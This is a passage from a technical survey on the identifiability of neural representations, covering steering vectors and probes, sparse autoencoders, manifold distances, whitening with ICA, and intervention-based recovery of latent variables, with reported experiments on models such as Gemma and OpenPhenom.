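We add a steering vector v to a code c to change the output. For an autoencoder, g′(Ac + Av) = g(c + v), so v has the same effect in the second run only if we replace it with Av. A probe w becomes A⁻ᵀw instead. Steering vectors and probes are easy to confuse because both are lists of D numbers.

In the slant and thickness example, let (0, 1) be both the probe for thickness and the vector that increases thickness by 1 in the first run. In the second run, the probe is still (0, 1), but the steering vector is (1, 1). Someone who steers the second model by adding its probe vector would change slant and thickness by

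A⁻¹(0, 1) = (−1, 1)

so the digit would get thicker but also lean the other way.

A researcher doesn't need to know A if she re-estimates the steering vector in each run as the difference between the mean codes of two groups, since this difference changes from v to Av. But if she then scales the vector to length 1, its effect can differ between runs. The vector (1, 1) has length 1.41, so the scaled version would increase thickness by only 0.71.

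Removing a concept can go wrong in the same way. The usual method subtracts a code c's perpendicular projection onto v. In the first run, this sets thickness to zero. In the second run, it leaves thickness equal to minus half the slant, because A doesn't preserve right angles. Subtracting (w·c)/(w·v) times v, where w is the probe for thickness, sets thickness to zero in both runs.

Park, Nief and colleagues (2026), in *The Information Geometry of Softmax*, update the earlier work by letting the inner product vary from code to code. They treat two codes as close if they lead to similar predicted probabilities. To steer with a probe w, they take small steps Δ that satisfy

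Cov(g | c) Δ = εw

where Cov(g | c) weights each output vector by its predicted probability at c, and ε sets the size of the step. In exact form, this rule gives AΔ in the second run, as a steering vector should be. In practice the covariance matrix is nearly singular when the model is confident, so Park, Nief and colleagues add a multiple of the identity, which makes the result depend on lengths again.

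They compared this with adding the probe directly, using the language model Gemma-3-4B and the image-text model MetaCLIP-2. Both methods produced the desired concept, but theirs disturbed unrelated outputs less. In one example, their method moved probability from verbs such as "maintain" to third-person forms such as "maintains", whereas adding the probe gave much of the probability to the unrelated word "to" partway through. Direct addition did better for several concepts when the added vector was a difference between mean codes, as expected from the distinction between probes and steering vectors. All these tests were on the final softmax layer, but researchers often steer at earlier layers.

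### Sparse autoencoders

Interpretability researchers train sparse autoencoders on a model's codes to break each code into a few features. A typical sparse autoencoder approximates c by z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + …, where the feature directions dᵢ have length 1 and the activations zᵢ are never negative, and minimises

‖c − (z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + …)‖² + λ(z₁ + z₂ + …)

If a set of feature directions dᵢ reconstructs the old codes exactly, the directions Adᵢ reconstruct the new codes exactly. They may no longer be the best choice, though, because A changes the length of any reconstruction error, and rescaling the directions to length 1 changes the activations and so the penalty.

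Suppose the features (1, 0) and (0, 1) sometimes occur together, which gives the code (1, 1). Writing this code as a sum of the two features takes a total activation of 2, while a dedicated feature for the combination takes 1.41, which is 29% less. After multiplication by A, the two features point along (1, 0) and (1, 1), and their combination is (2, 1). Separate features now take a total activation of 2.41 and a dedicated one takes 2.24, which is only 7% less. If the number of features is limited, the sparse autoencoder for the first run is therefore more likely to use one for the combination. Two researchers could then publish different lists of features for models that differ only by a change of coordinates.

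Whitening the codes first would prevent this, because the whitened codes of two runs differ only by a rotation or reflection, which changes neither term of the loss. But the sparse autoencoder might then use many features to describe low-variance noise. How often the features change in practice has to be measured, because it doesn't follow from the mathematical argument of Yao and colleagues.

### A reproducible direction can mix several causes

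A finding that holds under every invertible linear map may still reflect the dataset rather than the process that generated it. Suppose one coordinate of the code encodes language and another encodes gender, and French texts in the training data are more often about men than English texts are. The difference between the mean codes of French and English texts might then be (1, 0.3). This direction would appear in every run, up to A, and steering along it would change gender as well as language. Comparing sentences with their exact translations could reveal the problem. For similar reasons, Park, Choe and Veitch built their concept directions from pairs of words that differ in only one respect.

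If the encoder is linearly identifiable in the structural sense, so that f(x) = Az, then column i of A is a steering vector that changes only zᵢ, and row i of A⁻¹ is a probe that reads only zᵢ. With enough labelled values of zᵢ, ordinary regression finds this probe. Without labels or further assumptions, nothing distinguishes these directions from any others. Joshi, Dittadi and colleagues (2026) warn in *Sparse Shift Autoencoders for Identifying Concepts from Large Language Model Activations* that the features of ordinary sparse autoencoders may also combine several concepts, so steering with them could change unrelated properties.

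### Distances along the data manifold

Researchers often care more about which data points are similar than about coordinates or directions. In an example from *Identifying Metric Structures of Deep Latent Variable Models*, two models trained on the same gene-activity data produced similar clusters of cells, but the distances between the clusters differed considerably. The paper proposes measuring distances along the data manifold, the surface that the decoder produces.

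To measure the distance between two codes, draw a curve between them in the latent space, decode every point on it, and measure the length of the decoded curve. The distance is the length of the shortest such curve. If the second run has f′ = h∘f and g′ = g∘h⁻¹, and c(t) is a curve in the first latent space, then

g′(h(c(t))) = g(c(t))

so matching curves have the same decoded length. This works for any smooth bijection h with a smooth inverse, so these distances are identifiable even when the codes differ by the swirl and linear identifiability fails.

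The cylinder decoder from earlier, g(c₁, c₂) = (cos c₁, sin c₁, c₂), shows the difference. It maps the codes (0, 0) and (0, 2) to points 2 apart. Multiplying the codes by A gives (0, 0) and (2, 2), which are 2.83 apart, but the new decoder still maps the segment between them to the same vertical line of length 2.

The theorem requires a closed and bounded latent space and a smooth decoder that never maps two codes to the same output. The decoder's Jacobian must have full column rank, so that no small step in the latent space leaves the output unchanged to first order. All the models must also produce exactly the same surface, which imperfectly trained models do only approximately. The theorem does not require labels or a special form of decoder. The paper also proves that ordinary Euclidean distances between codes can be identifiable only if this surface has zero intrinsic curvature, as a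 cylinder does.

The experiments trained 30 models from different seeds on each of two image datasets and measured how much the distances between 100 fixed pairs of images varied across models. On three classes of MNIST digits, with a decoder that met the assumptions, distances along the manifold varied less than Euclidean ones. The same was true for CelebA, a set of face photographs, although that decoder might map two codes to the same image. The paper takes less variation as its null hypothesis, so its p-values of 1.00 aren't evidence for it, but the t-statistics of −8.64 and −22.33 do indicate a clear difference. The comparison leaves out Mahalanobis distance, which takes much less computation and would be enough if the runs differed only by a linear map.

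Each distance also requires a separate optimisation, so comparing all pairs among 10,000 images would take about 50 million optimisations. And someone has to choose how to measure distance between outputs. If the outputs are photographs and distance is the difference in pixel values, a change in background brightness may count for more than a change in facial expression.

These distances can replace Euclidean distance or cosine similarity, but not steering vectors. On a curved surface, carrying a direction from one point to another can give different results depending on the path, so there may be no single direction for "more slant" that applies to every image.

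## Removing the remaining linear map

Linear identifiability does not determine which directions in the latent space correspond to individual latent variables. With D = 10, the unknown matrix A in f(x) = Az has 100 degrees of freedom. Whitening the codes removes 55 of them, and the remaining 45 describe a rotation. Determining that rotation requires a further assumption about the latent variables.

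### Whitening leaves a rotation

Let the codes f(x) have mean zero and an invertible covariance matrix Σ. The whitened code is

f̂(x) = Σ^(−½) f(x)

where Σ^(−½) is the symmetric, positive definite matrix whose square is Σ⁻¹. Its covariance is Σ^(−½) Σ Σ^(−½) = I. A second encoder f′ = A f has the covariance Σ′ = AΣAᵀ, so its whitened code is

f̂′(x) = Σ′^(−½) A Σ^½ f̂(x) = Q f̂(x)

The matrix Q is orthogonal, because QQᵀ = Σ′^(−½) AΣAᵀ Σ′^(−½) = I.

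In the running example, A has the rows (1, 1) and (0, 1). If the coordinates of f are uncorrelated with variance 1, then Σ′ has the rows (2, 1) and (1, 1), and Q has the rows (0.89, 0.45) and (−0.45, 0.89). Whitening has turned the shear into a rotation by about 27 degrees. It can't remove this rotation, because whitened codes have identity covariance however we rotate them.

### ICA finds the rotation

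Suppose the latent variables are independent with variance 1. Each coordinate of a whitened code is then a sum q₁z₁ + … + q_D z_D whose squared weights add up to 1. We need a measurement that can detect when such a sum contains only one variable.

One candidate is excess kurtosis, the average fourth power of a variable with mean zero and variance 1, minus 3. It is zero for a Gaussian. If the latent variables have excess kurtoses κ₁, …, κ_D, the sum has

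κ = q₁⁴κ₁ + … + q_D⁴κ_D

The fourth powers of the weights add up to less than 1 unless one weight is 1 or −1 and the rest are zero. Mixing therefore reduces the sum of the kurtoses' absolute values, so we can look for the rotation that makes this sum largest. Changing the signs or order of the coordinates doesn't affect the sum, so an ambiguity up to a signed permutation remains.

For example, a uniform variable has an excess kurtosis of −1.2, so the absolute values for two independent uniform variables sum to 2.4. After the 27-degree rotation above, each coordinate mixes the two variables with squared weights of 0.8 and 0.2. Each coordinate then has an excess kurtosis of −0.82, and the sum of the absolute values falls to 1.63. Undoing the rotation brings it back to 2.4.

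A function like this that ICA maximises over rotations is called a contrast. Nelson and colleagues use the FastICA algorithm, whose default contrast is a smoother function built from log cosh. The rule that at most one component may be Gaussian comes from a 1994 theorem by Comon, which they quote. The theorem covers contrasts that detect any kind of dependence.

ICA cannot separate two Gaussian components because their joint distribution is the same in every direction, with zero kurtosis throughout. If two of five latent variables are Gaussian, ICA can still find the other three, but it can determine the last two only up to a rotation in their plane. A single Gaussian component causes no problem, because only one perpendicular direction is left for it.

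ICA also has trouble with nearly Gaussian components. With 1,000 data points, the excess kurtosis of a Gaussian sample has a standard error of about 0.15, so a true value of 0.1 would be hard to distinguish from zero. This is a problem for variational autoencoders and LeJEPA, because both push the codes towards a Gaussian distribution and so remove the non-Gaussianity that ICA needs.

If the latent variables are dependent, ICA still returns an answer, but it may be wrong. Suppose (z₁, z₂) is uniformly distributed over a diamond with corners on the axes. A diamond is a square turned by 45 degrees, so z₁ + z₂ and z₁ − z₂ are independent, and ICA will return those instead of z₁ and z₂. If the pair is uniformly distributed over a disc, rotating it doesn't change its distribution, so ICA's choice of rotation is arbitrary, even though neither variable is Gaussian.

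### How the error between runs carries through

Two trained encoders agree only approximately after the best linear map, and the remaining error might tip ICA towards a different rotation. Theorem 2 of Nelson and colleagues limits this effect. If a model is statistically ε-nearly identifiable up to invertible matrices, then after whitening and ICA it is ε′-nearly identifiable up to signed permutations, with

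ε′ = Kε + K′ε²

where K and K′ don't depend on ε. The theorem assumes the following:

- The codes are bounded, and their variance in every direction is at least some λ > 0.
- The matrices that relate the encoders have singular values between two fixed positive numbers.
- The contrast function has bounded first and second derivatives.
- At the ICA optimum, the contrast curves downwards by at least μ > 0 in every direction of rotation, and it still does after small changes to the codes.
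- The only ties for the optimum are signed permutations.

None of these conditions requires independent latent variables. In the diamond example, ICA would return z₁ + z₂ and z₁ − z₂ on every run, and this consistency is enough for a statistical claim. Recovering the true latent variables requires the stronger assumptions of Theorem 3, including independence.

The constants can be large. K is roughly proportional to 1/μ, and with a kurtosis contrast, components with a tenth of the excess kurtosis have a tenth of the curvature. Whitening also magnifies errors in directions with little variance. If no code is longer than 1 and the weakest direction has a standard deviation of 0.1, the bound for the whitening step alone turns an error of ε into 1,010ε. (The published formula for K also omits a term from the preceding lemma, which makes K larger but leaves the form of the result unchanged.)

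For realistic decoders, the near-isometry theorem gives an ε larger than the latent diameter, so combining the two theorems gives no useful numerical guarantee. The argument also shows only that a matching optimum exists near the old one, and FastICA can stop at a different optimum.

### Pretrained models and image benchmarks

Nelson and colleagues applied ICA separately to each model in the pretrained pairs described earlier, then matched the resulting coordinates. For MAE-timm and MAE-original, this brought the average distance between codes to 0.145, which closed 59% of the gap between the best permutation (0.197) and the best rigid map (0.109). ICA closed 25% of the gap for the Pythia language models, 38% for the CheXpert masked autoencoders and 40% for the ResNet classifiers.

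This is real progress for a method that never sees paired codes, but most of the misalignment remains in three of the four pairs. The rigid map is also a lenient benchmark, because whitening followed by ICA can undo stretches and shears as well as rotations. The best linear map is arguably a fairer comparison, and measured against it, ICA closed only 19% to 34% of the gap.

To test whether ICA recovers the true factors, they trained plain autoencoders on four image datasets and varied only the weight decay. Three scores run from 0 to 1. Modularity is high if each code coordinate depends on one factor, compactness if each factor affects one coordinate, and explicitness if the codes contain all the information about the factors. The averages over the datasets were:

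| Model | Modularity | Explicitness | Compactness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain autoencoder | 0.39 | 0.76 | 0.25 |
| Plain autoencoder with ICA | 0.65 | 0.83 | 0.40 |
| β-VAE | 0.59 | 0.81 | 0.55 |
| β-TCVAE | 0.58 | 0.72 | 0.59 |
| BioAE | 0.54 | 0.75 | 0.36 |

The β-VAE is a variational autoencoder with a larger weight on the KL term, the β-TCVAE penalises dependence between code coordinates, and BioAE uses constraints inspired by biological neurons.

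The earlier conclusion that most of the ambiguity on such images is linear is based on the rise in modularity from 0.39 to 0.65. The 0.06 lead over the β-VAE is less secure, since 0.05 of it comes from one dataset, Shapes3D, which consists of simple rendered objects. On MPI3D, which consists of photographs of a real robot arm, ICA raised modularity only from 0.42 to 0.44, while all three specialised models did better and the β-TCVAE reached 0.51. An appendix table also includes QLAE, an autoencoder with discrete codes, which had higher modularity on all four datasets.

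The researchers used the true factors to choose the best weight decay and training step for every model in the comparison. A user without labels couldn't do this, so the scores describe the best case. The researchers also departed from the theorem's procedure by running FastICA without whitening, because the autoencoders had twice as many coordinates as there were factors and whitening would have amplified noise in the unused ones.

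### Biological signal in cell images

In drug discovery, biologists photograph cells after disabling a gene and look for changes. Differences between plates, microscopes or laboratories, called batch effects, can hide these changes. Nelson and colleagues took codes from OpenPhenom, a large masked autoencoder for such images, and trained decision-tree classifiers to tell perturbed cells from controls. They tested the classifiers on plates not used to train them. The scores below are AUROC, the probability that a classifier ranks a random perturbed image above a random control.

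| Gene | Raw codes | Whitened | Whitened, then ICA | Whitened, then random rotation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CYP11B1 | 0.663 | 0.692 | 0.709 | 0.678 |
| EIF3H | 0.682 | 0.724 | 0.749 | 0.725 |
| HCK | 0.670 | 0.693 | 0.711 | 0.668 |
| MTOR | 0.663 | 0.690 | 0.705 | 0.679 |
| PLK1 | 0.803 | 0.811 | 0.815 | 0.792 |
| SRC | 0.660 | 0.694 | 0.706 | 0.676 |

A rotation keeps all the information in the codes, but a decision tree splits on one coordinate at a time, so the choice of axes affects its predictions. This makes the random rotation a good control. For MTOR, the ICA axes beat random ones by 0.026, and ICA performed best for every gene. Its gains over whitening alone are small, between 0.004 and 0.025.

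These scores show that the ICA axes suit the classifier, but they don't directly show that some coordinates carry biology and others carry batch effects. As further support, the researchers report that the quarter of coordinates most useful for detecting the perturbation had a larger advantage over the rest after ICA than before. Predicting the plate from each group of coordinates would test this separation more directly.

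### Sparse changes between pairs of texts

The Sparse Shift Autoencoders of Joshi and colleagues are an alternative to ICA for finding the axes. They rely on the idea that two texts usually differ in only some of their concepts. The method takes the codes of a language model as given.

Let s be the vector of concept changes between two texts, leaving out concepts that never change within a pair. If the language model's codes are linear in the concepts, the difference between the two codes is Ms for some matrix M. The method trains an autoencoder with an affine encoder and decoder to reconstruct these differences, using one coordinate per concept.

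The first result does not require sparsity. If M has linearly independent columns and the observed changes span every direction, perfect reconstruction determines s up to an invertible matrix. The second result also requires the learned codes to have, on average, no more nonzero entries than s.

Suppose half the pairs change only language and half change only gender, so s has one nonzero entry for each pair. The mixed code (s₁ + s₂, s₂) has one nonzero entry for the first half and two for the second, or 1.5 on average, so the constraint excludes it. In general, any mixing adds nonzero entries, so only reordering and rescaling remain possible. Each column of the decoder is then a steering vector for one concept.

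For this argument to work, the pairs that leave a given concept fixed must collectively change all the others. If language and gender always change together, both the true code and the mixed one have two nonzero entries, so the constraint can't distinguish them.

The sizes of the changes must also vary continuously. Suppose every change has size 1, and the patterns (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1) are equally common. The true code and the mixture (s₁ − s₂, s₂) then both average 4/3 nonzero entries, so minimizing that average cannot distinguish them. A switch from English to French has no obvious intermediate sizes, so this assumption is doubtful for many concepts. A failure of the first assumption, linearity, would be worse because the same concept change would move different texts in different directions, and no single steering vector could represent it.

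In practice, Joshi and colleagues penalise the sum of absolute values instead of counting nonzero entries, and they don't assume the number of concepts is known. With the language model Gemma-2-2B and word pairs involving two correlated concepts, their method had an MCC of 0.90, against 0.58 for GemmaScope, a published set of ordinary sparse autoencoders. On real texts about refusing requests, their method scored 0.62 and GemmaScope 0.61. The advantage is clearest on data built to fit the theory, and they don't claim their method always beats ordinary sparse autoencoders.

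### Nonnegative and sparse latent variables

Zhou and Klindt give two more ways to remove the linear map for the softmax classifiers described earlier. The first applies when the code has as many dimensions as there are latent variables and the classifier depends on all of them. It assumes that the latent variables are nonnegative and follow independent exponential distributions within each class. The codes must also be nonnegative, with a fixed average variance within classes. Under these conditions, among the best classifiers, the one with the smallest average squared code recovers the latent variables up to order and positive scaling.

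The proof starts from f(x) = Az. Since Az can't be negative for any nonnegative z, every entry of A is nonnegative. The average squared code equals a constant plus a positively weighted sum of products of different entries in the same row of A. These products are all zero only if every row has a single nonzero entry. The example matrix A fails because its first row, (1, 1), makes one of these products positive.

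In simulations, the MCC was 0.994 when the assumptions held. It fell to 0.770 when the researchers gave a tenth of the latent values a negative sign, and to 0.049 when they did so for half. A correlation of 0.5 between the variables had little effect on the MCC. Replacing the nonnegative output with an unrestricted one reduced the MCC only to 0.968, while removing weight decay reduced it to 0.829, so weight decay mattered more than the nonnegative output in this experiment.

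The second route allows more latent variables than code dimensions, provided that at most k are active at once. For example, three latent variables can share two code dimensions along the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1). If only one can be active, the code (2, 2) must mean that the third variable is 2, but if two can be active, it could also mean that the first two are both 2. The theorem rules out this ambiguity by requiring that Av ≠ 0 for every nonzero vector v with at most 2k nonzero entries.

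We can use this theorem to recover z once we know A, but someone interpreting a trained network has to learn A as well. Zhou and Klindt tested both problems with 16 latent variables in eight dimensions. Recovery was almost perfect when A was known, but when it was unknown, the MCC was about 0.86 for one active variable and lower for two or three. These results make it plausible that sparse autoencoders can find individual latent variables, but don't guarantee it.

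### Interventions on single latent variables

An experimenter who can hold one latent variable still needs neither independence nor sparsity. Ahuja and colleagues start from the polynomial theorem, which gives f(x) = Az + b. They then add data in which an intervention fixes zᵢ at one value while the others vary, and require one code coordinate to be constant on those data. That coordinate has the form

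e zᵢ + a·z₋ᵢ + b

where z₋ᵢ contains the other latent variables, e and b are numbers, and a is a vector of weights. If the others fill a small ball in D − 1 dimensions, the coordinate can stay constant only if a = 0. It then equals zᵢ up to scale and shift. The learner doesn't have to know which variable the experimenter fixed, or at what value, and one intervention per variable identifies them all.

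The last step uses only the affine relation, so it also works after any other theorem that recovers z up to an affine map. We can apply it to a trained encoder by looking for the direction in which the codes from the intervention don't vary. In the running example, fixing z₁ at 1 gives the codes (1 + z₂, z₂). The first coordinate minus the second is always 1, and on the rest of the data this difference equals z₁.

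If an intervention fixes two variables at once, every combination of them is constant, and we can't separate the two. The same problem arises if the other variables obey an exact linear rule. For example, if z₃ = 2z₁ throughout the intervention on z₂, then z₃ − 2z₁ is constant too and can be mixed into the code for z₂. If g* isn't polynomial, many interventions that fix the same variable at different values still identify that variable approximately, but only up to an invertible, possibly nonlinear function.

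Many real interventions change a variable's distribution without fixing its value, so no coordinate is constant. Ahuja and colleagues prove a weaker result for interventions that make the target variable's range independent of the variables that influence it. Each learned coordinate may still mix some latent variables, but not all of them.

They also show that no intervention is necessary if the range of each latent variable does not depend on the values of the others. With two latent variables, this means the possible values fill a rectangle, even if some parts of it are much more common than others. The variables can therefore be correlated, which ICA does not allow. However, the method relies on the edges of the data, so a few outliers or an empty corner could change which axes it finds.
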